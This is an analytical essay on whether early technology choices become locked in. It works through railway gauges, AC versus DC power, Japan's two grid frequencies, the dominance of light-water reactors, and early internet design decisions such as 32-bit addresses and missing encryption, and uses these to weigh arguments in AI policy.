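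In Europe, the Netherlands and the German state of Baden abandoned their broad gauges in the 1850s, when their networks were small and their neighbours offered valuable traffic. Spain and Russia exchanged little traffic with the rest of the Continent until conversion had become very expensive. Puffert reported an estimate of $5 billion for Spain. Russia's engineers chose a broader gauge because they thought it was more advanced. The common belief that it was chosen to obstruct invaders is wrong.

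A country can also add a new gauge without removing the old one, as Japan and Spain did. Japan built its first high-speed line to standard gauge in 1964 because its existing gauge of 3 feet 6 inches was unsuitable for such speeds. The gain in speed justified a separate network, but the difference in gauge has made it harder to extend high-speed services onto older lines.

### Direct and alternating current

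Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. Millard reports in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* (1992) that Edison chose this voltage because higher ones made his lamps unsteady and shocks more dangerous. His system led at first because it was complete, with generators, meters, fuses and lamps designed to work together. It also suited crowded business districts, where customers lived or worked close to the station.

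The weakness of direct current was that, at 110 volts, companies could not economically send power more than about a mile. Edison's improved three-wire system extended this to about six miles. The limit came from power lost as heat in the wires. The power delivered is the voltage times the current, while the power lost is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. For the same power delivered, raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth, or allows a wire with a hundredth of the copper for the same loss.

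Alternating current reverses direction many times a second. This makes its voltage easy to change with a transformer, in which a varying current in one coil of wire produces a current in another coil nearby. A station could send power at thousands of volts and reduce the voltage near the customer. George Westinghouse's company began selling such systems in the United States in 1886. The advantage became very large as cities grew and engineers planned to use distant waterfalls, and the Niagara Falls project adopted alternating current in the 1890s.

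Alternating current had little effect on commercial supply until the late 1890s, according to Millard's trade statistics. Trams and lifts needed motors that started powerfully and ran at variable speeds, and direct-current motors did this better. Local governments also protected their own small stations. Niagara's two largest customers converted much of the power they received to direct current.

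They could do so with a rotary converter, a spinning machine that converts between alternating and direct current. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, summarises a study of it by the economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn. The machine helped one side more than the other, even though it worked equally well in both directions. The French version of their study, *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), associates it with the growth of alternating current and the removal of direct current from American power supply.

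The rotary converter helped alternating current more than direct current. A city company with a converter could close its small generators and buy cheaper power from a large, distant station, while its customers kept their motors and lamps. Its old network, which had been an obstacle to alternating current, became a market for it. Direct-current stations gained no similar advantage because they still had no cheap way to send power over long distances.

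### Edison's campaign

Edison tried to stop alternating current by persuading the public that it was too dangerous. From about 1887, the two sides fought a propaganda war in which his engineers killed dogs, calves and horses with high-voltage alternating current. According to Illumin, an engineering magazine at the University of Southern California, his ally Harold Brown tried to get high-voltage lines outlawed.

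Lawmakers did not ban alternating current. In 1892 a merger turned Edison's companies into General Electric, which promptly began making alternating-current equipment. But Millard found that fear of shocks led to strict rules, which slowed alternating current in North America and halted it for a time in Great Britain. It is hard to say how much of that fear came from Edison's campaign and how much from real accidents. At most, the campaign helped delay the adoption of alternating current.

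Direct current disappeared from homes and offices very slowly. ETHW's *AC vs. DC*, an article in an online history of engineering, reports that Manhattan's last customer kept it until 2007. Direct current is still useful for transit systems, long undersea cables and some computer centres. North American homes now use alternating current but still receive about 120 volts, roughly the voltage of Edison's direct-current system, probably because the companies that sold alternating current wanted to supply the kind of lamps people already had.

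### Japan's two frequencies

Alternating current required suppliers to choose a frequency, measured in cycles per second, or hertz. In the 1890s the electricity company in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 hertz, while the one in Osaka bought American generators that ran at 60. Each frequency spread through the surrounding region, and eastern Japan still uses 50 hertz while western Japan uses 60.

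Engineers cannot connect the two grids directly, because all the generators on an alternating-current grid must be synchronized. Converter stations must turn the power into direct current and then back into alternating current at the other frequency. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, these stations could transfer only about 1 gigawatt, and Tokyo's supplier imposed rolling blackouts. The capacity has been 2.1 gigawatts since 2021, a little over 1 percent of Japan's peak demand, and the grid companies plan to raise it to 3 gigawatts by March 2028.

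Frequency converters have helped preserve Japan's split between two grid frequencies. Neither frequency is much better than the other, so the main benefit of standardizing would be the ability to share power across the country. Adding converters provides some of that benefit without replacing equipment across half the country. Network address translation later reduced the pressure to replace IPv4, an old internet standard, in a similar way by easing its shortage of addresses.

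### What makes an early choice reversible

A later technology can displace an early choice if it performs much better, as alternating current did over long distances. Brunel's gauge also had an advantage, but the commissioners thought it was worth little to most users, and using it meant losing through traffic. The size of an advantage therefore has to be judged for a user already connected to others. By that measure, standard gauge was much better for southern American railways in 1886, although 5-foot track was at least as good for running trains.

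A cheap converter can also make it easier to override an early standard, because each owner can switch without waiting for the rest. This happens only when one system is clearly better. When two systems have similar merit, a converter removes much of the reason to choose between them. Without a cheap converter, users need an organisation that can move them together. Puffert found that common ownership of railways with different gauges was by far the most important way of achieving this. The American cartel coordinated separate companies, while the Australian states, which could not buy each other out, failed to coordinate for decades.

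These conditions can partly substitute for one another, and all of them depend on the cost of changing. In Puffert's simulation, every run ended with a single gauge when conversion was free, but only 47 percent did when conversion cost one and a half times as much as in his main case.

| Early choice | Was it open? | Did a small group decide it? | Did it last? | Could people have known better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
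| Stephenson's gauge | Yes, a rival bid had a wider gauge | Largely, through one engineer and his pupils | Yes, for about two centuries | No, he followed local practice |
| Brunel's gauge | Yes, on the Great Western | Yes | For over 50 years | Partly, since he foresaw speed but underrated through traffic |
| Direct current for city supply | At first, but less so as distances grew | Yes, Edison's companies | For decades, in shrinking areas | Partly, since the limit on distance was soon clear |
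| Japan's frequencies | Yes | Yes, a few equipment buyers | Yes, for some 130 years | Probably not, as nobody planned a national grid |

The choices that lasted longest were the ones people made with the least thought about the future. Stephenson greatly influenced the world's railways, though his son's evidence suggests he was not trying to. Brunel's system disappeared, even though he had thought much harder about what railways would need.

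The best example of a chance to shape a technology deliberately is one that people missed, in Australia in 1853. The outcome was still open, a few officials could have decided it, and the result has lasted for more than 170 years. The British commissioners had published a detailed account of the harm from mixed gauges seven years earlier, and the colonies had at first agreed on a common gauge. London could have prevented most of the trouble with an order that would have cost at most £20,000 to carry out. This fits Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree of path dependence, and it happened among governments, where the two had expected such mistakes to be harder to correct.

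## The choice of reactor for nuclear power

Governments also made the early decisions about nuclear power, and very few people took part. In the late 1940s Hyman Rickover, an American naval officer, began looking for a reactor that could drive a submarine, and he ended up with one that used ordinary water under high pressure. Most of the world's nuclear power stations now use related designs. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that the navy's work gave ordinary water a head start over designs that may have been better at making electricity. This is the strongest case of a few officials fixing the form of a transformative technology.

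### What goes into a reactor

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and a few more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, splits readily, and it makes up 0.72 percent of natural uranium. The new neutrons also move too fast to split it efficiently. A moderator slows them down, ideally without absorbing many. A coolant carries the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine.

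Ordinary water, or light water, is cheap and can both slow the neutrons and cool the reactor. But it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel needs a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, typically a few percent. Raising that share, called enrichment, takes a large and expensive plant. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. A graphite reactor can too, but it needs a separate coolant because graphite is a solid.

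| Design | Moderator and coolant | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water does both | Compact core and cheap water, but enriched fuel | Losing the water stops the chain reaction, but the fuel can still melt |
| Heavy water | Heavy water does both | Natural uranium fuel and no shutdown to refuel, but heavy water is expensive | A separate tank of cool moderator can absorb heat, but boiling in the coolant speeds up the reaction |
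| Gas-graphite | Graphite moderator, carbon dioxide coolant | Hotter gas turns more of the heat into electricity, but the core is large | The core heats up slowly if cooling fails, but hot graphite can burn if air gets in |

There are two main kinds of light water reactor. A pressurised water reactor keeps its water from boiling and passes the heat to a second circuit, where steam forms. A boiling water reactor makes steam in the core.

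The compact core that suits a submarine is also a weakness. The physicist Richard Jones explains in Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* that radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, and the fuel can melt if it isn't cooled, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Hot steam can also react with the metal around the fuel to make hydrogen, which exploded at Fukushima in 2011. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a Soviet design that combined a graphite moderator with light water coolant.

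### From submarines to power stations

Rickover ran two submarine reactor projects in parallel, as Touran recounts in *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020). Alvin Weinberg and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had suggested pressurised water. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be small, and naval engineers already knew how to handle water. Rickover at first preferred a sodium-cooled reactor, which had silent pumps and promised high efficiency. General Electric had started that project as a civilian power reactor, but the navy took it over in April 1950 because of rising tension with the Soviet Union.

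The sodium-cooled prototype reactor leaked. Rickover was building the submarine *Seawolf* at the same time, so its reactor had the same leaks, and the navy later replaced it with a pressurised water reactor. By then the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in January 1955, had shown that the pressurised water design worked.

In Cowan's account, the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 then created a rush to build a civilian plant. The United States wanted to show that it led the world in peaceful uses of the atom, and adapting the navy's reactor was the quickest way to do so. President Eisenhower had just cancelled a troubled reactor for an aircraft carrier, and Rickover's team turned that project into the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station opened in 1957 and, according to Touran, cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent coal or oil plant.

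Cowan counts about 100 reactor types under consideration in 1955 and about 12 in 1958. Most of the hundred were only ideas on paper, so any programme would have discarded many of them. But this narrowing was over before anyone had much experience running a commercial plant.

The government kept supporting the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear research, paid for much of the development work, and from 1957 a law capped what plant owners would have to pay after an accident. In 1963 General Electric began selling boiling water reactors at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon did the same with pressurised water reactors. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, count 14 of these plants and report that both companies lost heavily on them. In Puffert's terms, both were sponsors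 who priced below cost to win the market.

The fixed-price offers created demand that continued after they ended, and utilities ordered another 44 plants in the following year and a half. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants began operating, utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, with almost no evidence of what a plant would cost to build or run. Real construction costs per unit of capacity rose by 440 percent between plants started in 1966–67 and those started in 1974–75.

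The last step in Cowan's account is the export of light water reactors to Europe. Westinghouse was selling pressurised water reactors to Belgium and France by the 1960s, and France abandoned its own gas-graphite design at the end of that decade. Cowan concluded that light water was already entrenched when rival technologies were ready for the market.

### Cowan's evidence on performance

To argue that this mattered, Cowan needed some sign that light water was not the best option. The main evidence was the load factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it actually produces. Light water reactors averaged 63 percent and heavy water reactors 73 percent. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt heavy water plant would produce about 876 gigawatt-hours more a year than a light water plant of the same capacity, or 16 percent more. Cowan also cited a cost comparison between Pickering, a heavy water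 station in Ontario, and Zion, a light water station in Illinois, which showed no advantage for light water.

Neither comparison is conclusive. A load factor leaves out the cost of building the plant and filling it with heavy water. Pickering and Zion had different owners and regulators, so a difference in their costs may have little to do with the reactors. Cowan admitted that nobody could prove light-water reactors inferior, because rival designs never received the same investment.

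Light-water reactors have since improved a great deal. The average load factor of the world's reactors, most of them light water, was 83.7 percent in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The largest gains came in the 1980s and 1990s. The old gap therefore did not come from a permanent defect in the design, although engineers never had hundreds of heavy-water reactors to learn from.

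### How the rival designs performed

The United States did try alternatives to light water. From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission invited utilities to build demonstration plants of several kinds. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light water proved the most economical and reliable, both in these plants and in earlier experiments. The table, based on their history, shows how four rivals fared. The Fermi plant was a fast breeder, which has no moderator and is meant to produce more fuel than it consumes.

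| Demonstration plant | Design | What happened | Earlier American experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam | Graphite moderator, sodium coolant | Equipment failed, and the Commission dropped the concept in 1964 | An experimental reactor from 1957, with a significantly different design |
| Fermi | Fast breeder, sodium coolant | Part of the core melted in 1966 | An experimental breeder whose core had partly melted in 1955 |
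| Piqua | Organic liquid as moderator and coolant | Started late, and the Commission ended its support for the concept in 1963 | One experimental reactor from 1957 |
| Carolinas-Virginia | Heavy water | Delays and operating problems | One experimental power reactor from 1960, and another from 1962 |

These results count against the idea that an obviously better reactor was available. Demonstrations of light water reactors went much more smoothly. Touran reports that the pressurised water plant at Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts, reached full power in January 1961 and cost 23 percent less than projected.

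The reactor designs still did not get equal trials. Gillespie and colleagues list nine experimental light water power reactors that had started up by the end of 1962, but only two that used heavy water. The navy had also spent years developing pumps, valves and welding methods for pressurised water. The Fermi contract took effect before the licensing hearings were complete, although the Commission's safety advisers wanted more research first. The Commission also reduced the number of designs before they could compete for customers.

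Even a light water plant could fail if it departed from familiar engineering. Pathfinder, a boiling water reactor with a built-in section for heating the steam further, never entered commercial operation. The trials are therefore good evidence that ordinary light water reactors were the easiest to get working in the early 1960s, but much weaker evidence about which design would have produced the cheapest electricity after another twenty years of work.

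The Commission soon stopped that work. Milton Shaw, who had worked for Rickover and led the Shippingport team, took charge of reactor development in 1964. As Rofer recounts in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015), from about 1968 Shaw put his division's resources into a sodium-cooled fast breeder and ended research on the other designs. He seems not to have seriously consulted the senior staff of the national laboratories. Weinberg, whose team had proposed pressurised water for submarines, was reportedly livid.

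Rofer, who worked in a reactor division that closed because of this decision, thinks it probably shaped today's American nuclear industry more than any other decision since the Manhattan Project. That seems too strong, because utilities had already ordered dozens of light water plants by 1968. Shaw made light water's lead harder to reverse but had little to do with creating it, and the breeder he wanted was never finished.

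### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

Britain tried a rival design for much longer. The country's first large reactors, at Windscale, made plutonium for bombs. Britain had no enrichment plant yet, so the reactors had to use natural uranium, which led engineers to choose graphite as the moderator. Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, used carbon dioxide as a coolant and supplied electricity as well as plutonium. Its operators had to remove the fuel early to keep the plutonium suitable for weapons, so the plant used more fuel and produced more waste. Britain then built a series of power stations based on Calder Hall.

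In the 1960s the British government had to choose between American light water reactors and a new British design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, and it chose the British one. Henderson later called this one of the government's biggest policy errors in an influential article. Jones argues on Soft Machines that Britain had its own lock-in, since its engineers had world-leading expertise in gas cooling and sincerely believed in it. They also had doubts about the safety of pressurised water.

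The cost gap between Britain's gas-cooled and pressurised water stations may have been smaller than the gas-cooled programme's reputation suggests. In 1980 ministers expected Torness, one of the last gas-cooled stations, to cost £1.1 billion. Jones considers this similar to the final cost of Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water station, and both took eight years to build. But the Torness figure is a forecast made during construction, and the earlier gas-cooled stations had gone badly.

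Gas-graphite reactors got a full-scale trial. The International Atomic Energy Agency's table *Permanent Shutdown Reactors* lists 44 that have closed. The eight still operating are all in Britain, where both reactors under construction in July 2026 use pressurised water. The British government backed gas cooling for decades but could not make the reactors attractive enough for other countries to keep buying them or for Britain to keep building them.

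This weakens Cowan's case for gas-graphite more than it weakens the case for heavy water. Heavy water reactors, which India still builds, had better load factors than light water reactors in Cowan's data, even though Canada developed them with far less money than the United States spent on light water.

### Light water's share in 2026

The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* lists 417 operating reactors. Light water is used in 350 of them, which make up 84 percent of the reactors and 90 percent of their capacity. Another 46 use heavy water. Light water's share of new construction is higher still. The IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025) lists 62 reactors under construction in December 2025, of which 57 were light water, four were fast breeders and one was heavy water.

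By November 2026 the number of reactors under construction had risen to 82 in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*, which uses a slightly different count. Eight of the ten most recent projects to start were light water reactors. The other two were an Indian heavy water reactor and a 600-megawatt gas-cooled reactor at Xuwei in China, which began construction that month and follows a 150-megawatt Chinese plant. Canada, the home of heavy water power, started building a small boiling water reactor in June at Darlington, next to four heavy water units.

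John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, gives several reasons why newcomers struggle. Setting up a reactor industry is very expensive, operators learn from reactors like their own, and regulators wrote many of their rules around light water. Lindberg thinks a crisis in light water would more probably stop countries building reactors at all, because the public would lose confidence, than give rivals an opening. The *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development* reports that American utility executives rejected radical departures from proven technology when they set out what they wanted from future plants.

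Lindberg sees more hope for a new design in a niche market, such as industrial heat, where experience with light-water reactors counts for less. The Chinese gas-cooled project fits, because its planners want it to supply steam to chemical plants. One large reactor doesn't threaten light water's position, though. Murakami (2021), in *A historical review and analysis on the selection of nuclear reactor types*, expects light water to remain the main technology towards the middle of the century.

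Some of this persistence comes from how long reactors last. Those that closed in 2025 were nearly 49 years old on average. But companies still choose light water for new sites, seventy years after the *Nautilus* went to sea, so the early choice clearly passes the persistence test.

### What Rickover and the Commission could have known

The choice of a civilian reactor was still open in the mid-1950s. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union were pursuing designs different from the American one, and gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. The choice of a submarine reactor was probably less open. The Soviet navy also used pressurised water in its first nuclear submarines, which suggests that the need for a small, reliable engine led engineers to that design without Rickover.

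The decision to adapt the submarine reactor for power stations on land was more contingent. A handful of people in the White House, the Commission and Rickover's office made it, and they had about as much influence as any group in these histories. But the boiling water reactor, another light water design, came from separate work at Argonne National Laboratory and General Electric, and it was the first type that American companies sold at a fixed price. Some form of light water reactor would probably have become important even if Shippingport had used another design.

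The case for leverage is weakest on foresight. Rickover needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull, run for long periods and be safe to repair at sea. Fuel costs mattered little because the navy could use highly enriched uranium. A power station, by contrast, has plenty of room, must sell its electricity at a competitive price, and may stand close to a city. Rickover chose well for submarines, and Western navies still use pressurised-water reactors. But his success doesn't show foresight about the best way to supply electricity in 2026, which he was not trying to find.

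The officials behind Shippingport had civilian power in mind, but they chose the design that could be ready first. Nobody had operated a commercial reactor, so nobody could have known which design would be cheapest in the long run, and experts still disagree about it. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice was second-degree path dependence at most.

The Commission could have known that the question was unsettled, and its demonstration programme suggests that it did. Paying for more trials was the right response under Cowan's bandit model. But the Commission built large plants before the small experiments had solved basic problems, then gave up on several designs after one bad result. Meanwhile, fixed-price sales committed utilities to light-water reactors before the trials had finished. A slower programme would have had a better chance of finding a superior reactor, if one existed,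 but would have sacrificed the speed the government wanted.

Engineers had much better foresight about safety. By the 1960s they had identified the loss of cooling water as the worst accident they thought possible, and they planned a facility in Idaho to test it. Rofer reports that Shaw's division cut back safety research because the existing reactors had run for a decade without serious problems. She suggests that continued research might have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. That is hard to establish, since operators' mistakes contributed to the first and a tsunami caused the second. But the Commission could have kept studying a danger its own engineers had found, even without knowing which reactor was best.

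## The design of the internet

American officials cut back research on a reactor accident that engineers had already identified. Writers on AI policy tell a similar story about the internet, in which experts warned about security, governments did little, and the flaws became permanent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains a prominent version. The state's governor requested the report, and it informed California's later AI law.

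They argue that the internet's first protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, were designed when networks served a small community of people who trusted each other. By the time the network had grown, its security flaws "had effectively become locked in", and the opportunity to secure the protocols had passed. They conclude that governments should get safety built into AI early, because such opportunities are temporary.

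Their evidence does not fully support their claim. They cite a 1976 article on computer security, but it is about operating systems, the software that runs a single computer, not network protocols. They also cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the United States between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP a year, but much cybercrime relies on fraud, stolen passwords or faulty programs, which better protocols would not have prevented.

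The internet's early designers also made many separate choices, and some lasted much longer than others.

### How TCP/IP beat the official standards

The internet divides messages into small blocks, or packets, and sends each one separately. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain invented this method independently in the 1960s, so some kind of packet network would almost certainly have appeared without either of them. Engineers disagreed about how such a network should work. IBM and the telephone monopolies wanted "virtual circuits", which set up a connection before any data moves, as a telephone call does. The French engineer Louis Pouzin preferred datagrams, which are packets that travel independently without a connection.

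IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts how this became a contest between two standards. In 1975 Pouzin and Vint Cerf, an American computer scientist, submitted a datagram protocol to the international body for telephone standards, which rejected it as too risky. Cerf then joined ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He and Bob Kahn had already used Pouzin's idea in a design that became TCP/IP. IP addresses and forwards packets, while TCP runs on the computers at each end and makes sure all the data arrives in order. Many of Cerf's former colleagues instead joined Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI, which the International Organization for Standardization began in 1977.

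By the mid-1980s OSI seemed certain to win. Large computer companies and European governments backed it, and the US Defense Department accepted advice to move from TCP/IP to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that supported OSI from August 1990.

But OSI was slow to produce usable standards. Anyone interested could take part, and the computer and telephone engineers never settled their dispute over datagrams, so the standards included both designs. ARPA paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, which forced its contractors to switch. Companies could also use TCP/IP for free, but had to buy the OSI standards on paper, one copy at a time.

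In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to the Spectrum article, Chiappa (2013) thought the article gave too little weight to TCP/IP's existing users. Their numbers created a network effect that helped TCP/IP beat OSI.

The American government issued both orders, but the 1983 order succeeded and the 1988 order failed. In 1983, ARPA owned the network, could disconnect anyone who refused, and had a working replacement. In 1988, the Commerce Department could tell agencies what to buy but had no comparable control over the companies and universities those agencies wanted to reach. Official support therefore mattered less than working software and control over a network that people already used.

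Cerf, Kahn and their sponsors at ARPA clearly influenced which protocols the world uses. But they did not design the protocols for business, and the government's main network excluded commercial traffic until 1992. It is also hard to say how different an internet built on the rival OSI protocols would have been. It would still have connected computers from different makers and could have used datagrams. It might have arrived later and cost more, and telephone companies might have had more control over it.

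### Thirty-two bits

Every packet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and destination. In 1977 Cerf decided that each address should be 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. The original plan used 8 bits for the network and 24 for the computer. *IPv4 address length technical design* quotes a statement in which Cerf explained that he and Kahn had assumed perhaps 128 countries would each build two national networks, making 256 in all. Each network could have 16 million computers, which seemed plenty when computers were large, expensive and shared by many people.

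Other engineers wanted longer addresses. Braden (2016), who was present, recalled that Jon Postel and Danny Cohen strongly urged variable-length addresses. Cerf feared that these would make the software too complicated and deter the Defense Department. He added in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* (2019) that programmers worried about the extra processing, and that he did not want another round of testing. A third group favoured 128 bits, which he thought excessive.

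Longer addresses would have noticeably slowed transmission on the slow lines of the time. Many packets carried just one typed character. In the version of TCP/IP that became standard, such a packet has 40 bytes of headers, including 8 bytes of addresses. With 128-bit addresses, the headers would have taken 64 bytes, and each keystroke would have occupied the line almost 60 percent longer.

Cerf's choice of 32-bit addresses was reasonable for what he thought was an experiment. He said in *IPv4 address size debate* (2009) that he had expected to design a production version if the experiment succeeded, but "we sort of neglected that step". Haverty (2019), another engineer on the project, recalled that colleagues who wanted to build a network for the whole planet considered 32 bits totally inadequate at the time. According to an exchange that Ruizendaal (2019) quoted, someone suggested 64 bits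 to Cerf around 1980, and Cerf said the change would be too disruptive. Ruizendaal thought it would have been no more disruptive than another change that the engineers made in 1981.

The switchover of January 1983 was probably the best opportunity to fix this. ARPA's contractors had to replace their software anyway, and the network had only a few hundred computers. By November 1988 the internet had over 60,000, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991).

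In 1992 the internet's technical leaders proposed dealing with the coming shortage of addresses by adopting an OSI protocol with longer ones. Engineers at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected the plan and removed the leaders. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who was on a committee overseeing the standards work, disagreed in another reply to *OSI*. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the options.

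The engineers instead defined IPv6, with 128-bit addresses, in 1996. A computer with only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only the older version, IPv4. An early adopter therefore had to keep IPv4 running or pay for a converter, and gained little until others moved too. This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described.

Network address translation made it easier to keep using IPv4 by letting all the devices in a home or office share one public address. The router gives each device a private address and rewrites the addresses on packets as they pass through. This saves many public addresses, but it makes it harder for an outside computer to start a connection to one of the devices. The internet kept growing even after the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011.

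*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that IPv6 accounted for 50.10 percent of users' connections to Google on 28 March 2026, the first time it had passed half. The average across several sources was 43 percent. National figures ranged from 73 percent in France to 4 percent in Egypt, with Spain at 10 percent. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026), from the registry that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the worldwide figure at 42 percent after weighting countries by their number of internet users. It explains that established providers wanted a return on their investment in IPv4, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile company Reliance Jio could save money by starting with IPv6.

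These figures measure how many users can connect over IPv6, but IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower. Bush (2026) pointed out that IPv6 made up only about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand data to each other. That figure may understate IPv6's share of all internet traffic, because the big video companies keep copies of their files inside internet providers' networks, and downloads of those copies never pass through an exchange.

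IPv4 addresses also remain valuable. CircleID's *June IPv4 Trends* reported record trading and rising prices in mid-2026. But some owners of large systems now have a reason to leave IPv4. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that big AI clusters can run out of private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power. Google now lets customers run some clusters on IPv6 alone, with converters to reach older systems.

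The choice of 32-bit addresses is strong evidence for the influence of early participants. One official made it when other options were available, and it has shaped the network for almost fifty years. But the harm was mostly extra expense and complexity, and it did not stop billions of people from going online.

### What the Morris worm exploited

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. Bommasani and colleagues report that it reached 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day, which would be roughly 3,000 to 6,000 computers. They treat the worm as a sign of flaws in the internet's foundations and say that the vulnerabilities remained after the court case against Morris.

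The worm got in through programming errors in two network programs, one for email and one for looking up information about users, rather than through a flaw in TCP/IP. It also guessed weak passwords and, as *Sendmail Debug Mode* describes, used lists of trusted machines from which people could log in without a password. According to RFC Editor's *Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a 1989 technical account, it succeeded only against two makes of computer running Berkeley Unix.

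Engineers could repair the programs quickly. Berkeley had a preliminary fix for the email program less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, according to *spaf on worm*. Administrators later replaced the old remote login tools with ones that encrypt the connection and check the other computer's identity.

One of the weaknesses did last, but it came from a programming language. The lookup program was in C, which lets a programmer store incoming text without checking that it fits in the space available. The worm sent too much text and overwrote part of the computer's memory with its own instructions. Programmers have since written a huge amount of software in C and related languages, and such errors still commonly cause serious security flaws. Safer languages exist, but rewriting old programs is expensive. The worm supports the idea that early choices can cause lasting insecurity, though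 C is a better example than the internet's protocols.

### What the protocols left out

The original protocols did have important gaps. They did not encrypt data, so anyone who controlled a line could read it. They also could not check a packet's return address, so an attacker can send a server a short question with the victim's address on it, and the server will send the victim a much longer answer. Thousands of these answers can overwhelm the victim's connection. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites, recorded a 215 percent rise in one form of this attack between the second and third quarters of 2026. Internet providers can block packets with false return addresses from their own customers, but they must pay to do so, and other networks get most of the benefit.

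Encryption was much easier to add. In the mid-1990s Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, introduced an encryption layer that runs on top of TCP. Only the browser and the website had to support it, and the equipment between them could forward packets as before. At first, mainly banks and shops used it. In the 2010s a non-profit organisation began giving away the certificates that websites need to offer encryption, and browsers started to warn people about unencrypted pages. Since about 2020, well over 90 percent of pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser have used encryption.

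Email and routing have been harder to secure. The original email protocol let senders write any return address they liked. Receiving servers can now check whether a message really comes from the domain it names, but only if the domain's owner has set this up. Most email providers can still read the messages they store.

Each network on the internet announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and for many years the neighbours had no reliable way to check these announcements. In 2008 Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally diverted much of the site's traffic from around the world. Address owners can now sign a record of which network may announce their addresses. These records cover more than half of all routes, but they do not verify the whole path, and they help only if other networks reject conflicting announcements.

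Such additions can also cause failures. In the second quarter of 2026, faulty signatures in the system that protects website names disrupted access in Germany, according to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026).

How long an early gap in security lasts seems to depend heavily on who has to act to close it. Web encryption spread because two parties could adopt it without waiting for anyone else, and because a few browser makers could put pressure on millions of websites. Securing email and routing requires cooperation among thousands of organisations, and unlike the southern American railways in 1886, they have no cartel that could set a date for them all to switch.

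### Whether better security was possible

Trust among early users only partly explains the lack of encryption. According to *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (Leyden, 2014), engineers had wanted an encryption layer in TCP/IP from the beginning. But strangers on an open network need a way to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography solves this problem, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman didn't publish the idea until 1976, two years after Cerf and Kahn published their design. A practical algorithm followed in 1977.

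Cerf knew of other methods from a classified project to build a secure internet for the US National Security Agency, but he could not share them with his colleagues, according to his remarks reported in Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*. The agency and its contractors developed another set of secure network designs in the 1980s, but the government withdrew its support in the early 1990s, CircleID (2019) reports.

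Practical public-key cryptography existed six years before the 1983 switchover to TCP/IP. It would still have been slow on the computers of the time, and someone would have had to run a system for confirming who owned each key. According to Slashdot's *What Vint Cerf Would Do Differently*, Cerf said in 2016 that he would probably try to include it if he could go back.

A more secure design might not have spread as widely. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the United States treated encryption products as munitions for about two decades and restricted exports of strong ones. TCP/IP with strong encryption would probably have come under these rules, so foreign universities and companies could not have copied it freely. TCP/IP also beat OSI partly because it was simple and free. If encryption had made it slower and harder to install, people might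 have chosen a less secure rival.

Early encryption would also have become insecure. The US government's standard cipher of 1977 used a 56-bit key, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days. If this cipher had been built into every device on the network, replacing it would have required another difficult upgrade.

The export rules themselves caused a problem of this kind. Vermeer reports that they slowed the use of encryption within the United States and led engineers to include deliberately weak options in some standards. The government had largely abandoned the rules by about 2000, but researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to the weak options in 2015 and 2023. These flaws came from an early government intervention in the name of security, whereas Bommasani and colleagues discuss mainly the harm from acting too late.

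### What happened to the open network

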